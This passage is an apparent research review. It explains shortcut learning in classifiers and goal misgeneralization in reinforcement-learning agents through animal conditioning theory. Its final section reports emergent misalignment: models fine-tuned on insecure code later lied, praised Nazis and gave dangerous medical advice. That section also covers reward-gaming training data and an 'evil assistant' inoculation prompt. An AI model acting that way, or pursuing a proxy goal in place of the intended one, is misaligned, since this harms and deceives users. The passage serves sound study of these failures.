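Hermann and colleagues show that availability matters but say less about how one feature suppresses another during training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea into a general account of neglected features in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

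Most classifiers train with a cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a network according to how little probability it gives the right category. For one example with two possible categories, the loss is:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

The margin, m, increases with the probability the network gives to the right category and is positive when that probability is above one half. Training changes each weight in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), which is the probability the network gives to the wrong category.

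At the start of training, the margin m is about 0, so the training signal for every useful feature is multiplied by 0.5. Suppose the network quickly learns an easy feature that raises m to 5. The multiplier falls to 0.0067, which makes the training signal for the second feature about 75 times weaker. That feature still predicts the category as well as before, but the network has almost no error left to correct.

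Pezeshki and colleagues liken networks that rely on one of two predictive features to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's unconscious movements. A closer parallel, which they do not draw, is with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, in which a second cue stops gaining strength once the first accounts for the outcome. The rule's prediction error can reach zero, but the cross-entropy signal only shrinks toward it, so the network keeps learning the second feature at an ever slower rate.

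They formally define feature 1 as starving feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. They proved that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in networks wide enough to behave as linear functions of their weights. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the proof does not show the training signal shrinking from step to step. The shrinking does follow from the formula for the loss, but the formula doesn't show how much of the neglect in a real network is due to the shrinking. Hermann and colleagues add that "strength" in this theory mixes availability with predictivity.

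In one demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two curved groups of points on a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes. When a small shift left a narrow horizontal gap between the groups, it used only the horizontal axis, even with longer training.

They also proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs. This keeps a network from becoming extremely confident based on one feature, so some error remains for it to learn others from. They tested it on handwritten digits colored red or green. Color matched the label on 80% or 90% of training images, while the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time because a quarter of the labels were wrong. At test, color matched the label on only 10% of images.

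| Training method | Accuracy with color alone | Accuracy with color and shape |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.4% | 23.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | 9.4% | 67.2% |

The first column is an element test for color, and the second puts color in conflict with shape. Both networks had learned color, since both were wrong about as often as color was misleading. Only the network with the penalty mostly followed shape when the features conflicted. Testing color alone would have shown no difference in accuracy between the networks. However, gradient starvation isn't needed to explain the ordinary network's preference for color, because color was also the more predictive feature in training. The researchers also used the test condition to choose the strength of the penalty, so the result shows what the method can do when someone already knows which feature will fail.

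### The neural tangent kernel

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a second explanation for why networks rely on shortcuts. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. If a step on a photograph of a duck on a lake greatly changes the output for a photograph of a gull at sea, the kernel has a large value for that pair. In very wide networks, the kernel hardly changes during training, so researchers can calculate it beforehand.

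The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the examples that the network learns independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue, written λ in this literature, which sets its speed of learning. If the loss is the squared error, the error along an eigenfunction after time t is:

remaining error = starting error × e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate. The leading eigenfunctions are those with the largest eigenvalues.

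A small linear example, which is not from Lim and colleagues, illustrates this. Suppose each of two features is either 1 or −1, the core feature always matches the category, and the shortcut agrees with it on 95% of examples. The eigenfunctions are the sum of the two features, with an eigenvalue of 1.9, and the difference between them, with an eigenvalue of 0.1, so the network learns what the features have in common 19 times as fast as it learns which one to rely on. When the error along the sum has fallen to 1% of its starting value, 78% of the error along the difference remains. The core feature then has a weight of 0.60 and the shortcut 0.39. The network already classifies every training example correctly, but the shortcut still has a lot of control. With enough further training, the weights would approach 1 and 0.

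Lim and colleagues analyzed linear networks trained on clusters of examples, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. The eigenfunctions associated with large clusters had larger eigenvalues, so the network learned them faster. They also kept more influence after training had finished. For clusters that lie in perpendicular directions, the size of the final weight is:

weight = πr / (v + πr²)

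Here π is the share of examples in the cluster, r is the distance of its center from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. For two clusters with 90% and 10% of the examples and r equal to 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09 if v is 1, so the larger cluster has about five times the influence. If v is 0.01, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.99 and 0.91. A common feature dominates the trained network only if examples vary enough within each cluster. An analysis that assumes very little variation, as Hermann and colleagues' does, would not show this effect.

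Lim and colleagues proved that as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows very large, a linear network divides its reliance between features as it would under squared error. Shortcuts can still dominate under squared error, so gradient starvation, which depends on the fading signal of the cross-entropy loss, can't be the only reason they dominate.

They then measured availability in a pretrained ResNet-18 by how closely a set of labels matched the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. In Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, the shortcut labels were more available than the correct ones. But they had found those shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's mistakes, so this was not a forecast. Their measure also reflects how common a feature is, so it is less separate from predictivity than Hermann and colleagues' amplification. In a simpler test on digit images, enlarging a corner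 patch from 1 to 49 pixels increased its availability. A researcher could make a forecast by choosing candidate features and ranking them by availability before training.

### Absent or merely unused

A network that does not use a feature may have failed to learn it, or may have learned it but given it little weight. The same question arose for overshadowed cues in animals, and in some experiments the animals later showed responses to the cue that they had not shown in the first test. Researchers can look for the unused feature directly in a network.

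Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested the networks on the original kind of image and on birds against a plain gray background. The table gives accuracy on the group of images that each network classified least accurately.

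| Match between background and bird in training | Original images | Birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| No background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on backgrounds that always matched failed on most of the hardest images in the conflict test but did almost as well as the others in the element test, so it could evidently recognize the birds. The network in the last row, which had never seen a background, also scored only 75.2% on the original images. Unfamiliar surroundings can therefore lower accuracy even when a network has no shortcut to follow.

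These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and could have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a second picture in the bottom half. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks classified images by the digit every time the halves conflicted. A decoder could still recover the bottom picture when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the halves disagreed on just 1% of training images, the decoder could tell even cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained only on those photographs.

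Hermann and Lampinen's hard feature, by contrast, was decodable only when the network was using it. Whether a feature remains decodable apparently depends on how complex it is and whether the training data ever separate it from its competitor. Decoding can also overstate what a network learned in training. Hermann and Lampinen could decode color perfectly from parts of an untrained network, so a fair test compares the trained network with an untrained one.

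If the network represents the neglected feature, retraining only the last layer should make the classifier use it. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the category, and matched or outperformed more complicated methods. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that one such method, which trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst, also succeeds largely by reweighting features in the last layer rather than by learning better ones.

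In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the last layer brought significant gains only when the new data were better balanced than the old. Earlier work had suggested that it helped even if the new images were just as unbalanced. They used two image and two text datasets, and varied the balance of the groups separately in the original training and in the retraining. The learning rules would predict this result, since trials that separate two cues can shift control between them. Retraining the last layer on balanced data also worked about as well as training the whole network on such data, which suggests that the earlier layers had kept most of what was needed. All of these networks were pretrained, so the result may not hold for one that learns everything from the biased data.

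However, *Freeze then Train* (2022) reports that ordinary training can damage core features when they are noisier than the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that networks remained susceptible to the shortcut.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured which layers of a network account for the errors a shortcut causes. They trained some blocks of layers on images with a shortcut and others on the same images without it, then compared errors on shortcut-free images. The early layers contributed most to encoding the shortcut, and the later layers to forgetting the core features. No single block accounted for the whole effect in any of the four architectures. A network can therefore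 partly lose a neglected feature as well as underuse it, and retraining the last layer can fix only the underuse.

### What planted features can show

When researchers plant the features themselves, they can change one property at a time and attribute a change in the network's behavior to that property. They also know the optimal classifier, which they need to judge whether a network relies on a feature too much. These experiments are good evidence that availability affects which feature controls a classifier and can outweigh predictivity.

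Experiments with two planted features can't show which features a natural dataset contains. A photograph of a cow includes grass, horns, fur, a horizon and patterns nobody has named, and many of these can't be varied without changing others. Even Waterbirds is partly artificial, because its makers chose the two features and pasted them together. In natural data, the best predictor may also be a combination of many weak features. In images where texture matters, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* found that networks relied on a few coarse patterns even though the many fine ones together were more predictive. A two-feature experiment would not have revealed this competition.

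A forecast for natural data therefore depends on someone first listing the right candidate features. Decoding from an untrained network can rank color above shape, but it can't identify a shortcut that nobody thought to test for. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hospital's metal marker on X-rays as a real shortcut for detecting pneumonia, and decoding would miss it unless someone tested for the marker.

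## Reinforcement-learning agents that follow the wrong feature

A classifier that relies on the wrong feature gives a wrong label, but a reinforcement-learning agent that does so can competently carry out a long series of actions that takes it to the wrong place. CoinRun is the best-known case. Later experiments on hundreds of agents more closely resemble conditioning experiments in their design.

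### How often the agent misses the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, then tested it on new levels with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles as it ran to the end of the level.

The agent sometimes touched the coin by accident, which makes the failure hard to measure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved right, with or without a jump, got it in 55.50%. The gap is too large to be chance with so many levels, but it may not mean that the coin had any control over the agent. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with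 the coin in plain view behind it.

A better comparison would test the trained agent in levels where the coin is invisible. If it touched the invisible coin as often as a visible one, the sight of the coin would have no control over the agent's path.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the same work, also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. The more often the coin was placed randomly in training, the less often the agents ran past it at test. According to Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2% was enough to prevent the failure. Even 2% is a large number of levels. A level lasts at most 1,000 steps, so an agent that trains for 200 million steps plays at least 200,000 levels, and at least 4,000 of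 them would have the coin elsewhere.

Varying the coin's position within a small part of the level during training may be enough for an agent to learn to pursue the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also used CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization*, and their companion website of the same name describes an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand fifth of the level. The agent learned to get the coin wherever they put it. The website offers videos rather than a success rate, and some of the videos are hand-picked.

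### The value estimate and the policy

The CoinRun agent has a policy, which chooses actions, and a value estimate, which predicts future reward and helps train the policy. Both use the same image-processing layers, but Langosco and colleagues found that the two came to depend on different features.

They tested the value estimate on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This is close to an element test, because they varied the coin separately from the position in the level. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate were less clear. They highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, so the coin may have had a small effect.

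To test the policy, the researchers made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The estimated value was highest just to the left of the wall, so an agent seeking the highest value would have stopped there or come back. The policy was therefore following a direction, while the value estimate depended on the wall or something near it.

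The agent learned two things from the same levels, one in its value estimate and the other in its policy. It wasn't weighing one feature against the other, because the value estimate guides training but the policy acts without it at test. Testing only one part would have missed what the agent had learned in the other. Experimenters who recorded only which way rats leaped from the jumping stand made a similar mistake.

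### CoinRun as a conditioning experiment

CoinRun's training levels contain a compound of cues that all accompany reward from the start, as in overshadowing, although Langosco and colleagues don't present it that way. The table lists the main candidate cues.

| Cue | Validity in training | Visibility and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Perfect: touching it always brings the reward | A small object that comes into view near the end |
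| End wall | Perfect: it always stands beside the coin | A large object that comes into view at about the same time |
| Rightward motion | Imperfect: it leads to the coin but also into pits and monsters | Available from the first step |

The policy followed rightward motion, although validity alone would favor the coin or the wall. This is perhaps because moving right is useful throughout the level, while the coin is visible only in the last part. Even then the coin is to the right, so the agent rarely needs to act differently because of it. The coin is therefore nearly useless for choosing actions in training, even though it is the only source of reward.

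Moving right is also something the agent does, whereas overshadowing concerns cues that the learner perceives. An agent that always moves right may not need any cue to tell it where to go. In this respect it resembles Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons, which pecked equally at every pitch after training in which pitch never indicated whether to peck. The value estimate matches overshadowing more closely, because the wall and the coin are both visible objects that could predict the reward.

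Overshadowing predicts that the coin will have less control in an agent trained on the usual levels than in one trained on the coin without the competing cues. It also predicts that the cue the agent learns fastest by itself will dominate. Neither prediction has a proper test in these experiments, which lack several controls:

- An agent trained on the coin alone, in levels with no end wall and with the coin equally often to the left and right, matched for the number of rewards.
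- An agent rewarded for reaching the end of levels that have no coin. The speed at which it learned would provide an advance measure of salience.
- A test of the trained policy with the coin present but no end to run to.
- A rewarded test, like Wilkie and Masson's with pigeons, to see whether the agent learns to fetch a moved coin faster than an agent that has never seen one.

The agents trained with some moved coins show that the coin can be learned, but they don't replace the first control. They also learned that reaching the end without the coin brings no reward, so moving the coins made the end a less valid predictor of reward as well as removing a competitor. The CoinRun results are consistent with overshadowing but don't prove it.

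Koch and colleagues suggest that an agent is likely to learn substitutes for the true goal that are simpler, easier to predict, or encountered more often than the reward itself. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* contains a similar guess, that an agent will adopt the goal it can encode with the fewest parameters. A commenter on the post replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. The conditioning rules support the commenter's view, since a cue gains its advantage by being learned faster. Simple features tend to be learned quickly, so the two ideas often lead to the same prediction. An experiment to distinguish them would need a simple feature that agents learn slowly.

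### A corner, and too many keys

The same researchers found similar failures in mazes. In one task, the agent learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. As in CoinRun, an object and a position had both predicted the reward, and the agent followed the position.

In another task, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of collected keys at the edge of the screen.

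The key differs from a cue in a compound because it came before the reward rather than alongside a competing cue. In training, keys were scarce, so nearly every key led to another opened chest. Animals can learn to work for a signal that has regularly led to food. Psychologists call such a signal a conditioned reinforcer. Overshadowing and blocking don't explain why an agent would keep collecting keys once it has more than it needs.

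### Color against shape

When the researchers tested color against shape, the agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 tests. In an early version of the experiment, they trained the agent on a yellow gem, and it again followed color, choosing a yellow star over a red gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that in the largest mazes used in this test, the agent often couldn't see one of its two options. The program shrinks each image before the agent receives it, and in those mazes the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

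"Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning" describes more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified maze where both objects were always visible. To measure how often an agent would step on an object by accident, the experimenters made one object invisible. Agents heading for a yellow line still crossed the invisible object about 20% of the time, so the paper counts choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it. Experiments in CoinRun could include the same kind of control by measuring how often an agent touches the coin by accident.

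The researchers first trained 100 agents on a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many chose the line while others still chose the gem.

The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent trained on a yellow line can find it using either of those grids. If it uses the green one, it can easily detect a yellow gem or a green line but can barely detect a red line. An apparent preference for color or shape may therefore come from which grid the agent happened to use.

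Further tests partly support this explanation. On black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred a red line to a green line, and the rest preferred the green line. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer a yellow gem to a red line, as expected if they relied on the green grid. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it seems to have learned about shape as well.

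The backgrounds also affected the results. With the original textures, agents chose the red line over the yellow gem less often than they chose the green line over it, but this difference largely disappeared on black backgrounds. The textures varied in strength across red, green and blue, so they may have made the object easier to find in one grid than another. In conditioning terms, contrast with the background changed the salience of the two cues.

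When agents trained on a red line had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each object, and this result remains unexplained. The researchers expected the agents to choose the yellow line because they had only the red grid to use, and the two lines look the same in that grid.

These experiments show that a forecaster has to describe cues as the learner receives them. A person would see a choice between color and shape, but many of the agents received two grids of numbers that predicted reward equally well. Small differences at the start of training could then determine which grid controlled the agent's behavior, as in Vafidis and Rangel's simulations of overshadowing.

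Researchers who train only a few agents can miss rare preferences. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If such agents occur once in 512 training runs, a researcher who trained 100 agents would have an 82% chance of seeing none.

### Training on one goal and then another

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the closest test of whether conditioning results can predict an agent's behavior. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. They trained twelve agents on a single object each, one for every combination of four shapes and three colors. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced 96 more. Another 190 agents trained with an unrewarded distractor object in the maze, for a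 total of 298.

Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first. Some of the colors and shapes were new, and training had not taught the agents to choose between such pairs, so their choices could have been erratic. To test whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

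Shape generally controlled the agents' behavior more than color did. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, the color of the maze walls, was the weakest. But whether shape or color had more control depended on the particular shape and color. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects.

Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to their use of a convolutional network, a type that earlier work had found to favor shape. But Langosco and colleagues' agents also used convolutional layers, and they followed color. The mazes, objects and network details all differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. A ranking of features from one maze task can evidently be wrong for another.

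Features of the first goal also kept some control over the agent's behavior after training on the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts this, because a cue's strength changes only when the cue is present, and no blue diamonds appeared in the second stage.

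### A shared feature and blocking

When an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, red gained more control over its behavior, but the cross shape gained far less than it did in an agent trained only on a red cross. This pattern held on average across all the agents trained in two stages. Brown and Young relate it to gradient starvation and to networks' tendency to learn less readily as training goes on.

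The experiment also closely resembles Kamin's design. Red already predicts the reward when the cross is added, so the cross is partly redundant. The main difference is that red had trained together with a diamond rather than alone, so it had only part of the available strength when the second stage began. Blocking should then be weaker. If all the features are equally salient and the maximum strength is 1, the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives these results after long training:

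| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

After training on the red diamond, red has a strength of 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.5 for red and the cross to share. Red rises to 0.75 and the cross reaches only 0.25, half of what it would have reached without that earlier training. The last two rows show that the rule predicts an effect of order when the goals share a feature. It predicts no effect when they have no feature in common, as with a blue diamond and a red cross. Brown and Young found strong order effects when the goals shared a feature and none when they didn't.

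Their comparison across agents also suits a test of blocking. In one group, the agents' two goals shared a feature, while in the other, the first goal had a different feature in its place. Both groups trained for equally long and had already learned to earn rewards in mazes. Maes and colleagues considered this kind of comparison the fairest in animals. A general loss of the ability to learn is unlikely to explain a difference between the groups, since it should affect both.

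It is still not a complete blocking experiment. Every object had both a color and a shape, so Brown and Young could not present the cross without a color and instead averaged its score over crosses of every color. The experiment would also be closer to Kamin's procedure if the first stage trained red without any of the test shapes. Varying the length of that stage would show whether blocking increases with more prior training on red, as the rule predicts.

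### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its list of training goals. They took inspiration from Rescorla and Wagner and pointed out that their model, too, predicts blocking and overshadowing.

The model represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each color and shape, where the actual network has 4.8 million. It calculates the value of an object by adding up contributions from its features. A table of saliences, S, determines how fast each feature gains value and how far learning about one feature affects another. Training on a goal changes the ten numbers, w, as follows:

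new w = old w + [(1/τ − v) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ

Here φ lists the features of the goal, v is the goal's current value, and 1/τ is the value at which training stops. The difference (1/τ − v) corresponds to the prediction error. If a feature shared with an earlier goal already brings v close to 1/τ, the new feature can gain little value.

Many combinations of the ten numbers give the goal the required value, and together they form a flat surface. Each training stage projects the agent onto that surface, which means it moves the agent to the nearest point on it. The next goal has a different surface, so the agent moves again from the point it has reached. This extends the earlier picture of compound training, in which learning stops at a line of equally good answers.

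The fitted saliences reproduce the difference between crosses and diamonds. For an agent that starts with no preferences, the saliences imply that training on a red cross will give about 67% of the value to the cross and 33% to red. After training on a red diamond, red gets 56% and the diamond 44%, so the preference for shape over color holds only on average.

Brown and Young measured the model's error by how far its predicted choices differed from the actual ones, and compared it with simpler versions.

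| Version | Error, fitted to all agents |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 |
| Predicts every outcome equally often | 0.368 |

Any model that adds up feature values has an error of at least 0.125, and reaching that minimum requires fitting each agent's own choices. The full model came fairly close using 57 settings shared by all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for the equal-outcomes baseline. This test is relevant to the comparison with conditioning because it used saliences measured in one set of agents to predict the choices of others.

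But the model does little better than the version that ignores order, which is awkward for a theory whose main contribution would be to explain blocking. The choice of goals may partly explain this, since only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors had goals that shared exactly one feature, and order should have little effect in the rest. In the forecast from one stage to two, ignoring order raised the error more, from 0.185 to 0.202. Still, Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the effect of order.

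Each training history also had only one random seed. This matters little for averages over many agents, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that another seed could reverse a single agent's preference. The experiments used one network design, one training method and one kind of maze, and no agent trained on more than two goals in sequence. The assumption that feature values add up may also fail for goals that depend on a combination of features, as it does for some of the compounds that favor configural theory.

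### Finding the levels that separate the cues

If an agent follows the wrong feature because training never separated it from the right one, a designer can add levels that separate the two, but may not know which levels do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that searches for such levels.

They call a level distinguishing if an agent pursuing the substitute goal can do badly on it, such as a CoinRun level with the coin moved away from the end. Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed mixture and optimizes average reward, so if distinguishing levels are rare, an agent can ignore the intended goal and lose little reward. Armstrong and colleagues' agent still got the moved coin 59% of the time. If the coin were moved in 2% of training levels, an agent that missed it as often would lose at most 0.41 × 2%, or about 0.8%, of the available rewards.

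Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Training counts as successful if it comes within a set amount of the best possible average. If the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than that amount, an agent that pursues the substitute goal everywhere can still meet this standard. They prove that this can happen, not that it is likely.

Their alternative is based on regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. A second process picks levels with high regret for the agent to train on. An agent that ignores a moved coin will have high regret on levels with moved coins, so it will train on more of them until it learns to go to the coin. The researchers prove that if an agent comes within some margin of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, its average reward on new levels of the same kind will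 be within that margin of the best possible.

They tested this in three grid-world tasks. Distinguishing levels made up 0%, between 0.001% and 10%, or 100% of the training mixture. In one task, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in a corner, and in another, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third task used keys and chests.

| Task | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
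|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | About 10% |

Every regret-based method succeeded in the corner task when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. The most advanced version did well in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. But it used a program that calculated the best possible reward for each level, and such a program is rarely available outside simple games. When the same method had to estimate that reward from the agent's experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests task. The agent seldom did well enough by chance on the distinguishing levels to show how much reward it was missing.

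In conditioning terms, the method adds trials that separate the cues. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, any share of such trials should eventually give the valid cue full control, and the share should affect only how long this takes. The results suggest that it can take too long to help, since training for much longer only slightly reduced the share needed in the dish task. The corner task also needed about ten times as many separating levels as the dish task. This could be because a fixed position is more salient to these agents than an object, although the tasks differed in other ways.

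The method can't amplify distinguishing levels that never arise. When the original mixture contained none, the method worked only if the level-editing process could create them. It also needs a reward signal that is correct on those levels. If a designer accidentally rewarded reaching the end, the search would not reveal the mistake.

Too little variety in training can have the same effect when the right behavior depends on the circumstances. In another of Shah and colleagues' tasks, agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, and they kept collecting shields in longer tests after the monsters had gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had monster-free periods during training, and they switched to apples. Reynolds's pigeons likewise learned to follow shape under one lamp and color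 under another, but only because their training included both lamps.

Armstrong and colleagues took another approach to CoinRun. Their algorithm used images from the new levels, without rewards, to produce two possible goals, and a person chose between them. The agent trained on the chosen goal got the coin in 71.7% of levels. This result is hard for other researchers to check because the algorithm is proprietary, but it shows that a small amount of information can help once the alternatives are known.

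### Is a controlling feature a goal?

A reader could accept all of these results and still deny that they concern goals. A pigeon that pecks at red doesn't necessarily want red things, and an agent that always moves right may be following a habit. On this view, "goal misgeneralization" is a misleading name for stimulus control.

Koch and colleagues avoid part of this objection by saying that a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. They take this definition from the philosophical idea of the intentional stance, and it doesn't require the agent to represent the goal internally. Shah and colleagues use a similar definition but add that the agent must be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further training would enable it to do that task well. Measuring how fast a CoinRun agent learns to fetch a moved coin would test this requirement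 and show whether the agent had already learned anything about the coin.

The published version of the CoinRun work also includes a formal test. It compares how probable a path would be if the system were an agent pursuing some location with how probable it would be if the system were a "device" that reacts to whatever is directly in front of it. For a path that led reliably to the wrong location, the test gave a 99.99% probability that the system was an agent. For a path that wandered at random until it happened on a memorized route, the probability was about 7%. But the researchers generated these paths to illustrate the definition rather than taking them from the trained CoinRun agent, and a more capable kind of device might have explained them better.

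Whether "goal" is a useful description depends on what the agent does when its usual behavior stops working. The maze agent took different routes to the top right corner in different mazes, so its destination predicts its behavior better than a list of its turns. The evidence for a goal is weaker in CoinRun. An agent trying to reach the end of the level should stop there, but this one ran through the permeable wall, as expected of an agent that moves right and avoids obstacles. A level in which the agent had to go left around an obstacle to reach the right-hand end would help show whether it was heading for the end or just moving right.

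Coherent preferences don't settle whether an agent has goals either. A single set of scores could predict the choices of Brown and Young's agents, as if they valued some objects more than others. But such scores will also fit the choices of any learner whose tendency to approach an object depends on the summed strengths of that object's features. Few people would say that the Rescorla-Wagner rule has goals, yet combined with a simple rule for choosing, it would produce choices that fit such scores.

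*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may pursue the unintended one elsewhere. Tests in new situations can rule out some of the possibilities, as the test with the permeable wall did, but several descriptions may still fit the agent's behavior so far.

The difference between saying that the end of the level controls the agent's behavior and saying that it is the agent's goal matters less to a forecaster when the new situation only rearranges familiar cues. Both descriptions predict that the agent will run past the coin. Their predictions can differ when the agent has to find a new way to reach the end. An agent that only responds to cues may get stuck, while one that plans toward a destination may find another route. A forecaster can't tell which kind of agent it is just from knowing which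 cue came to control its behavior in training.

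## Language models fine-tuned on examples that fit several rules

The agents in these mazes had only a few colors and shapes to learn about. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning examples can match many more features, including the character of whoever might have written them. Fine-tuning strengthens some of these features more than others.

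*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, an earlier experiment in which Betley and others fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The training examples fit at least three rules, which differ only on new prompts.

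| Rule | Request for code | Ordinary question | Ordinary question formatted like code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| Behave harmfully | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Behave harmfully when the prompt resembles a coding task | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |

A model can learn more than one of these rules. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions and 65% of questions altered to evoke coding. The broad trait and the coding context therefore both had some control over its answers.

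### An instruction that already accounts for the trait

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried to influence which rule a model learns by changing the training prompts but not the answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short math problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then used both Spanish and capitals in general conversation. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for the test, the model almost never spoke Spanish but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect, suppressing capitals but not Spanish.

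The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code, on answers written to game their grading, or on unpopular tastes in art and music gave far fewer misaligned answers when the training prompts included "You are a malicious, evil assistant", though they still learned the narrow habits.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. They don't relate this to conditioning, but it closely resembles Kamin's explanation of blocking. The instruction corresponds to the noise that already predicted the shock, and the rest of the prompt to the added light. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 95%. The training signal is proportional to the probability the model gives to other words, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.05. This would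 be blocking in the weights, whereas Qiao tested blocking within a single input.

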